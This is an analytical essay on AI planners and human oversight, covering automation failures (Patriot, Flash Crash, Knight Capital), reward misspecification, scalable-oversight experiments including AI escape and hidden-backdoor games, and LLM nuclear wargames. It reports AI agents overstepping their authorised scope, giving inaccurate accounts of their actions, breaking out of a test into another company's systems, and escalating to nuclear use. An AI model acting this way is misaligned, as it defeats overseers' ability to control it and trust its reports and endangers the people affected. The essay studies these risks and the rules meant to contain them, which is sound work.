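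The British inquiry describes how little the operators could do. The Tornado was returning to base when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for this category were broad, and the aircraft's flight path met them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no reply, probably because of a fault aboard the Tornado. The Patriot crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited their access to the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

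The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked the time and independent information to use it well. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

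Iraq fired few missiles at the areas Patriot defended, but many friendly aircraft were flying. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight engagements certain successes and the ninth a probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile engaged. With around 60 batteries in the region, the board estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error that occurred once in a million observations could have caused several accidents.

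Unlike the Minab reports, the Patriot review gives some idea of how often the system worked, because it counts the missiles as well as the accidents. It cannot show how many people the missiles would have killed. The record supports using automation against ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time for discussion, but gives much less support for using the same settings when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

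### The Flash Crash

Financial markets are also systems of systems, in which prices depend on the trading software of thousands of separate firms. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. That September, staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

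Investors were already worried about government debt in Europe. An investment fund decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the market. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and rarely holds much for long, were among the first buyers.

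| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, start selling too. The E-mini falls by about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7 percent. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
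| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover. |
| By 3:00 | Most individual shares are trading near their earlier prices again. |

The fund had set its program to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyers have arrived. The extra selling pushes prices down further, and other programs sell in response. The fund's sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same fund, which took account of price and time and involved some manual trading, took more than five hours.

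A second problem followed in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too sharply, so that people could check whether the data were wrong. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders then matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

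The five-second stop in the E-mini seems to have worked better because it applied to everyone at once. No firm could sell during the pause, and buyers had a chance to return. Automatic systems had amplified the fall, but another automatic system helped to end it with a stop that no person could have organised in time.

Later evidence complicates the regulators' account. In 2015 the US government charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. His orders may have added to the selling pressure on the day of the crash, but how much they mattered is disputed. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. The evidence for feedback between programs is stronger than the evidence about who was most to blame.

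In 2010, the stock market's trading halts applied only to much larger falls in the whole market, so they did not trigger. Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company whose share price moved by 10 percent in five minutes. They later replaced this with a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. These rules give people time to look at what is happening, but they can also interact badly. On August 24, 2015, they triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Traders had trouble pricing a fund when some of the shares in it had stopped trading.

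### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American brokerage, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a mistake in installing software, according to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning. Knight had written new code for it, to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In the days before the launch, a technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers that sent out orders. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

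When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, a function that broke a customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough. But Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005 and nobody had tested Power Peg afterwards, so the server kept sending orders.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this made things worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute while the error lasted.

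Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they arrived. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop trading, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

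The new trading pauses could not have contained the loss. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 percent, so no others could have triggered a pause. The pauses protect a market from sudden price changes, but Knight needed limits on what its own systems could do, which an SEC rule had required since 2011. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule and others, and a rival took over the company the year after the loss.

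Four million trades were too many for anyone to check one by one. Checking eight servers would have taken minutes, and an automatic cut-off at the $2 million limit would have stopped almost all of the trading. For systems this fast, people may do more good by checking the installation and the limits beforehand than by trying to supervise individual decisions.

### The cost of slow decisions

Slow human decisions also kill people and lose money. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but did not use the ship's defences in time, and an automatic gun designed to shoot down missiles was on standby. ARI, which argues for limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for military AI because it processes information faster than any human team can.

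The blackout of August 14, 2003, is a civilian example. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed shortly after 2 p.m., and the operators did not notice. Several high-voltage lines failed over the next two hours. A joint US-Canadian task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider collapse. Nobody did, and about 50 million people lost power. Automatic disconnection would have been faster, but part of the problem was that the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, much as some Centcom staff reportedly did with Maven.

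Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, though each accident gets more attention. He is right to warn against judging a technology by its worst failures. But the comparison requires a count of all uses, and no such count exists for machine-assisted targeting. He also points out that automation increases the number of strikes. If a planner halved the error rate but led a force to strike four times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes would double.

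The cases on both sides have the same selection bias. Investigators studied Minab, Knight Capital, the *Stark* and the blackout because something went badly wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry when a reviewer correctly removes a school from a target list or a program prevents an overload.

These cases help show when speed is worth its risks. A missile or a failing grid may leave only minutes to act, and a utility can reconnect customers it has cut off. The school at Minab was a fixed building on a site that had been in the database for years. Leaving it off the first day's target list until someone had checked a recent image would probably have hindered the campaign very little.

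## What are the dangers of a planner more capable than its overseers?

The software that failed at Knight Capital and in the Patriot batteries was faster than its operators but no better at planning, and investigators could see afterwards what it had got wrong. A more capable planner is harder to supervise because its overseers may not be able to tell its good plans from its bad ones. It might pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively, or propose plans that nobody can check. Two such planners on opposing sides might escalate a crisis faster than governments can calm it. A planner might also act beyond its delegated authority. The evidence for these dangers varies a lot in quality.

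### A goal that leaves something out

A planner needs a score that it can calculate. "Restore power in the way that serves the region best" is too vague, so a utility might tell its planner to maximise the number of customers reconnected per hour. Suppose one crew has five jobs:

| Job | Customers | Hours of work | Customers per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern suburb | 6,000 | 2 | 3,000 |
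| Southern suburb | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Town centre | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Remote village | 120 | 12 | 10 |
| Hospital | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The planner follows the order in the table, so the village gets power after 21 hours and the hospital after 25. Repairing the hospital's line first would reconnect the hospital in four hours, but everyone else would wait four hours longer, adding about 60,500 customer-hours without power. The planner scores this order much worse because it counts the hospital as one customer.

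The utility can correct this by giving the hospital more weight. If the hospital counts as 5,000 homes, as in the earlier example, it comes third and gets power after eight hours. To come first, it would have to count as more than 12,000 homes. But if new faults keep being reported, almost any of them will rank above the village, so it could wait for days while the planner's score looks excellent.

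A storm manager can spot these omissions in a list of five jobs. A stronger planner may also find plans that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose the score counts every reconnection, even when the same home loses power and is reconnected again. A plan that repeatedly restores a weak circuit and lets it fail would score several times for the same homes. Suppose also that one plan in 10,000 exploits this flaw, and that every such plan outscores all the others. A planner that tries 90 random plans has less than a 1 percent chance of finding one, while a planner that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it.

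This is worse than the optimizer's curse, where more searching still tends to improve the chosen plan. Here, more searching makes it worse.

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated the effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one of their simulations, software controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The real aim was short journeys for everyone, but the software was scored on the average speed of the traffic. Smaller neural networks let the car join, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road because joining would have slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but also the average journey time, since the stopped car never completed its journey. In their other simulations too, more capable software often scored higher but did worse at the real aim.

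Planners built on language models may avoid the crudest of these mistakes. A manager who asks one to restore power after a storm probably doesn't need to explain that hospitals matter. But if nobody has written down how many homes should count as much as one hospital, the manager has no figure to inspect or correct.

### Plans that people cannot check

Some parts of a plan are easy to check even if the plan was hard to find. A storm manager can confirm that no crew has to be in two places at once, that the trucks have enough fuel, and that every line will be dead before anyone works on it. A coalition's staff can do the same for tanker fuel and airfield hours. Simple software can do most of these checks in seconds, and neither the software nor the staff needs to plan as well as the planner does.

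Other parts of a plan are predictions about what people will do. The repair plan may assume that the road authority will clear a road by midnight and that a neighbouring utility will lend six crews. A military plan may assume that an opponent will back down when reinforcements arrive. No calculation can confirm these predictions. People can judge a forecaster by its record, but it will have very little record in unusual crises.

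Small errors in such predictions compound. If a plan needs five independent predictions to come true and each has an 80 percent chance, the plan has a 33 percent chance of success. If the planner was overconfident and each prediction really has a 60 percent chance, the plan's chance falls to 8 percent. Few reviewers could tell an 80 percent prediction from a 60 percent one by reading it.

Reviewers usually rely on noticing when something looks odd. This works less well when the planner is better than they are, because its good decisions can look as odd as its mistakes. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but it was a strong move and AlphaGo won the game. KataGo made a real mistake when it left its ring of stones undefended, and that looked like a mistake too.

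Reviewers can also use AI to check AI. The simplest method is to have a second program look for flaws and show them to the reviewer. In debate, another method, two programs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is meant to let people follow arguments they could not have thought of, since each program can win by exposing the other's errors.

In the storm room, one program might predict that the road will be open by midnight. The other might cite the six hours that the road authority needed for the same job last winter, and the fact that it has not yet sent anyone. The manager could not check the prediction itself, but can phone the authority to check these claims. Debate would help less with an opponent's intentions, because the commander can't phone the opponent and expect the truth.

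Debate also requires the two programs to compete honestly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues tested it by having language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to get something past the other. From the results, they estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher on the scale used to rank chatbots. With a gap that large, people comparing two chatbots' answers would prefer the stronger one's about 10 times in 11.

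| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks. These estimates also assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, each supervising a system slightly stronger than itself. The success rates fall further as the capability gap widens.

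In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Engels and colleagues conclude that oversight should use tasks that favour the overseer. For a machine planner, that might mean requiring it to list every prediction its plan depends on, so that reviewers don't have to find them.

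The estimates are rough. They don't measure how well people would oversee a planner, because every overseer was a language model, and the games were much simpler than real supervision. The researchers also instructed the stronger models to deceive. A planner that makes honest mistakes would probably be easier to oversee than one that hides them, though some of its predictions would still be impossible to check.

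### Escalation between fast planners

Suppose one country moves its aircraft to other bases to protect them. The rival's planner classifies the move as preparation for an attack and recommends putting forces on alert. The first country's planner then treats the alert as confirmation that an attack is coming. People make this mistake too, but they usually take hours or days over each step, which gives leaders time to talk. An automatic pause helped end a similar chain of reactions in the Flash Crash, but no institution can pause both sides of an international crisis.

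In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that included a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, which is worrying because it turns a safety setting into a threat. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate. But this was one game, and we can learn more from it about how people might use such machines than about how the machines would behave.

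Researchers later put language models in the leaders' places. In a 2024 simulation described in a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained with human feedback, which developers use to make models follow instructions safely. Those models are now several generations old.

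*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

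At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and models reached it three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and an accident raised it to the maximum. Nuclear actions led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the menu.

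GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of the eight it played against the other models. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

In the games, the models usually forecast each other's moves fairly well, but their forecasts failed when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. Just before one of GPT-5.2's most extreme moves, Gemini noted that repeated empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but then predicted another threat. A staff relying on that forecast would have had no obvious reason to reject it.

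There are good reasons not to read these results as predictions of what AI would do in a real crisis. Nothing real was at stake, although that is also true of wargames with human players. The rules were a bigger problem. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, so the models may simply have been playing the game well. The storm planner example has the same problem, with customers per hour in place of territory.

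The wording of the prompts also seems to have mattered. One scenario included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. Payne replies that models given the same profiles and scenarios behaved very differently, so the prompts can't explain everything. He accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. More generally, War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players before such games can provide more than anecdotes.

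*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more restraint. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios with many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises where the choices ran from no escalation to nuclear use, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. When the question was whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, the models' answer was almost always no.

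GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain why it looked so much more dangerous in Payne's. Some of the gap comes from the way the studies count. A model that chose nuclear use in 2 percent of its decisions would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's study. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games. The rest of the gap probably arises because Payne's game has a rival who retaliates, territory to win and sometimes a deadline. A real crisis is more like the game in these respects, but real leaders have options that neither study offered, such as asking for more information.

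Less reassuringly, the benchmark found that the models were inconsistent. They answered each question five times, with the choices in a different order each time, and gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in national strategy. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more or less restrained than officials would be.

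Rivals might also use similar models, which could make the same mistakes. Suppose a satellite fails, each side's planner has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking the failure for an attack, and war starts only if both make this mistake. The chance of war is 1 in 10,000 if their errors are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if they always make the same errors. Within one headquarters, a program that reviews the planner's work may likewise miss the very errors the planner makes if both are built on the same model.

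How similar current models are depends on the subject. In the benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation, but none did on acquiring nuclear weapons. The benchmark compares the models' preferences, which may be a poor guide to whether they misread the same evidence. The models are also inconsistent, so two copies of the same model would often give different advice about the same crisis.

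Similar models don't always make a crisis worse. When Payne had Claude play against a copy of itself, the game escalated quickly and ended on turn seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so the results show only that both outcomes are possible.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on AI and war concentrates on risks such as "flash wars" and neglects the advantages AI might bring in bargaining. A planner that generates many options might find a compromise that tired officials would miss. But it would also have to recommend concessions, and none of Payne's models ever made one.

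### Acting beyond delegated authority

Suppose a utility lets its AI planner send the utility's crews anywhere, but requires it to ask permission before borrowing crews from a neighbouring utility or disconnecting a customer. Developers train agents to finish tasks despite obstacles, and having to ask permission is an obstacle too. Training an agent to be more persistent may therefore also make it less likely to respect its limits.

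OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

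Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model also showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

Britain's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes went outside the scope of its task in simulated tests even when explicitly told not to (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). In some cases the model reasoned that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had specifically forbidden it. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. OpenAI has also disclosed real incidents,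 including one in which its agents got out of a test and broke into another company's systems.

These were general-purpose agents, and nobody has published a comparable test of a machine planner in a command post or storm room. The DASH tools could not have overstepped their authority like this, because they only made proposals. OpenAI also found the problem in testing and held the model back from release. Still, the tests are good evidence that agents don't automatically get better at staying within their authority as they become more capable.

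Overstepping is especially harmful in a system of systems because other organisations own so much of the equipment. If the planner books a neighbouring utility's crews without asking, that utility's own customers may have to wait, although the utility never delegated anything to the planner. The utility may then refuse to help in the next storm. Inaccurate reports from the planner make this worse, because a manager who relies on them might not learn about the borrowed crews until the neighbour complains.

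Requiring permission for everything would avoid this in principle, but approval fatigue would probably undo much of the protection.

### In charge but unable to steer

A strategically superhuman agent, which outperforms the best human organisations at real-world action, would make all of these dangers more serious. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* asks when humanity would have "lost the game" to such agents. It considers milestones such as artificial general intelligence poor markers because they do not specify which capabilities matter. It argues that people can build strategically superhuman agents safely only if the agents' goals are compatible with human interests, or if people can understand and enforce limits on what the agents can do. On this view, humanity would have lost on the day someone created an agent that met neither condition.

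People could lose control without giving up any formal authority, even if the planner has no goal of gaining power. Suppose a commander approves every plan, but the planner supplies the picture of the situation, the options and the forecasts. A commander who rejects its advice has only the staff's weaker plan to use, and so loses more often than rivals who accept their planners' advice. After some years the staff approve almost everything and have lost the practice they would need to plan without it. The force may also have reorganised into so many small units that only the planner can coordinate them. The commander still signs every order, but could no longer notice that the campaign was going in a bad direction and change it.

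Engels and colleagues point out that if each round of oversight has even a small chance of failing permanently, the chance of keeping control shrinks with every round. If an organisation replaces its planner twice a year, and each new one has a 1 percent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that the organisation is still in control falls to half after about 34 years. If the risk is 5 percent each time, this takes about seven years.

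*Mohsen comments on Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that neither of the essay's two conditions is reliable, because people can't fully specify their interests and smarter agents may find ways around fixed limits. The harm from a wrong specification also grows with the agent's ability. Mohsen prefers agents that are uncertain about what people want, and therefore act cautiously, ask permission and defer to human control. The recent OpenAI models apparently weren't uncertain enough to ask permission. Mohsen's idea is attractive, but developers would have to train this uncertainty into an agent and check that it lasts, so they would still face the problem of oversight.

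Sceptics can reply that planning ability is only one part of power. An agent also needs money, equipment and access, and people control these. A better plan doesn't make crews drive faster, and a replacement transformer may still take weeks to arrive. In a system of systems, the owners of the other systems can refuse to do their part. Courts, auditors and voters are further obstacles. An agent that had to overcome all of these openly would give people many chances to stop it.

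This reply is convincing for today's planners, most of which have no authority to act on their own. It is weaker for future ones, because organisations voluntarily hand over access when it saves time or money, and a very capable agent might persuade owners to cooperate instead of forcing them. Physical limits also give more protection if people keep the means to work without the planner. A utility with manual switches and experienced dispatchers could turn off its planner during a storm and finish the repairs more slowly. Without them, it might have to keep running a planner it no longer trusted.

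## Which rules and safeguards are meant to keep people in charge?

Existing rules cover weapons in more detail than the software that plans how to use them. Most of the military rules are policies that a government can change on its own, or international declarations without legal force. A European Union law requires human oversight of AI in civil infrastructure, but these duties start only in December 2027, and military systems are exempt. For now, commanders and storm managers depend mainly on safeguards that their own organisations choose.

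### American military policy

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and whose latest public version is from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. The armed forces may build weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but senior officials must usually review them before development begins and again before units receive them. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against fast missile attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

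The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a planner that only recommends courses of action. The line between the two is unclear, though, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find and prioritise targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. Software that does the same work in a headquarters could fall outside the directive because it isn't part of a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions.

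A new version of the directive is overdue, or at least unpublished. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June 5, until September 3, to update it, and ordered a review every year after that. One aim was to make sure that AI systems respect the chain of command. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reported no public evidence of whether the update had happened.

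The memorandum also holds commanders accountable at every level, but that passage concerns surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, not bad plans or mistaken strikes. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses even the promises on civil liberties as lip service.

Another document, a revised doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, does deal with planning. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would be on the loop instead of in it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely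 autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

A narrower rule covers the writing of software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 8, Pentagon developers have had to get human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions and record which models they used. The rule would cover a change to the part of a planner that blocks dangerous orders, but not the plans it produces.

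The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which launched Agent Network among other projects, prioritizes speed. It aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release and sets up a board that can waive many internal requirements. It also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In October, Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that officials had deadlines for it. The new command could therefore take shape before the public sees the new directive.

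### Nuclear decisions and international texts

Governments have been most willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them.

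The joint statement is narrower than the American policy because it covers the decision but doesn't mention the information behind it. Under the statement, a leader could still give the order in person after software had misread a radar signal, predicted an attack and drawn up the options. Neither promise includes a way to check that it is being kept.

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws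 of war, and regulate the rest. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues still described controlling such weapons as an unsolved problem.

These talks, like the directive, are about weapons. The international texts that do cover machine planners are voluntary. The UN General Assembly has taken up military AI more broadly, and in December 2025 it arranged informal talks on the subject in Geneva. The other broad texts come from intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 Seoul summit covers decision-support software and calls for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The latest text, from A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, calls for governments to provide clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the two leading AI powers, the United States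 and China, did not.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers remain aware of automation bias.

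An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Software that decides when to re-energise a repaired power line would probably qualify, since an error could kill someone working on the line. Software that only schedules repair crews might not, even though its schedule determines how long a hospital waits for power. The list leaves out most supply chains, as well as air traffic, which the EU regulates mainly through aviation law.

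The organisation that uses a high-risk system has lighter duties than the provider. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and suspend the system if it notices a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these rules do not clearly require users to adopt the oversight measures that providers design. For example, a supplier might build a screen for comparing repair plans, but the utility might give its managers no time to look at it.

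They also doubt that Article 14 suits AI agents, because it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt it or reverse its actions. This objection is stronger for actions that can't be undone, such as one that electrocutes someone, than for those that can, such as sending out a utility truck.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until someone changes their design significantly, so a utility that buys a planner in 2026 may not have to meet Article 14 for years.

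The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's AI planning system is exempt, but if the army lends it to a utility after a storm, the Act can apply to that use.

### What makes human control meaningful?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons began to call for "meaningful human control" in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say precisely what this means in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

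- tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it
- tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, and approval isn't enough to meet them. Nobody updated the substation's flood threshold after the utility bought a mobile substation, so the threshold no longer reflects what the managers care about, and the system fails the tracking condition. If the engineer who set the threshold knows nothing about storms, and the storm manager doesn't know the threshold exists, the system fails the tracing condition too.

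The conditions are hard to measure, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how much a person has to understand. In a system of systems it is also unclear whose reasons the planner should track, because the utility, the road authority and the hospital may want different things.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not predict what it would do, or the commander, who could not control it. He also argued that nobody can punish a machine. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap.

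In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they could barely influence, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber, but the safety operator in the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case only partly supports Elish. Investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, but they also faulted Uber's safety practices and supervision of operators.

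A common reply to Sparrow is that the people who design, authorise and deploy a system can be responsible for what it does. Blycha and colleagues compare them to someone who sets in advance the prices at which a computer will buy and sell shares. That person is responsible for the resulting trades, despite approving none of them individually. People who could foresee the kind of harm an agent causes also remain responsible, even if they failed to predict exactly what it would do. The Australian defence department's policy similarly requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and a record whenever that responsibility passes to someone else.

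This seems a good answer to Sparrow in most cases, since somebody always decides to deploy a planner and can usually find out what might go wrong. It doesn't remove Elish's worry, because a named officer may have as little influence over the outcome as the operator at the screen. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that knowledge is scattered. The company that trains a model may not know how a utility will use it, and the utility can't inspect the model. A fair inquiry would ask whether the accountable person had the time, information and power to change the result and, if not, who had denied them these.

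### Approval for some actions and limits on the rest

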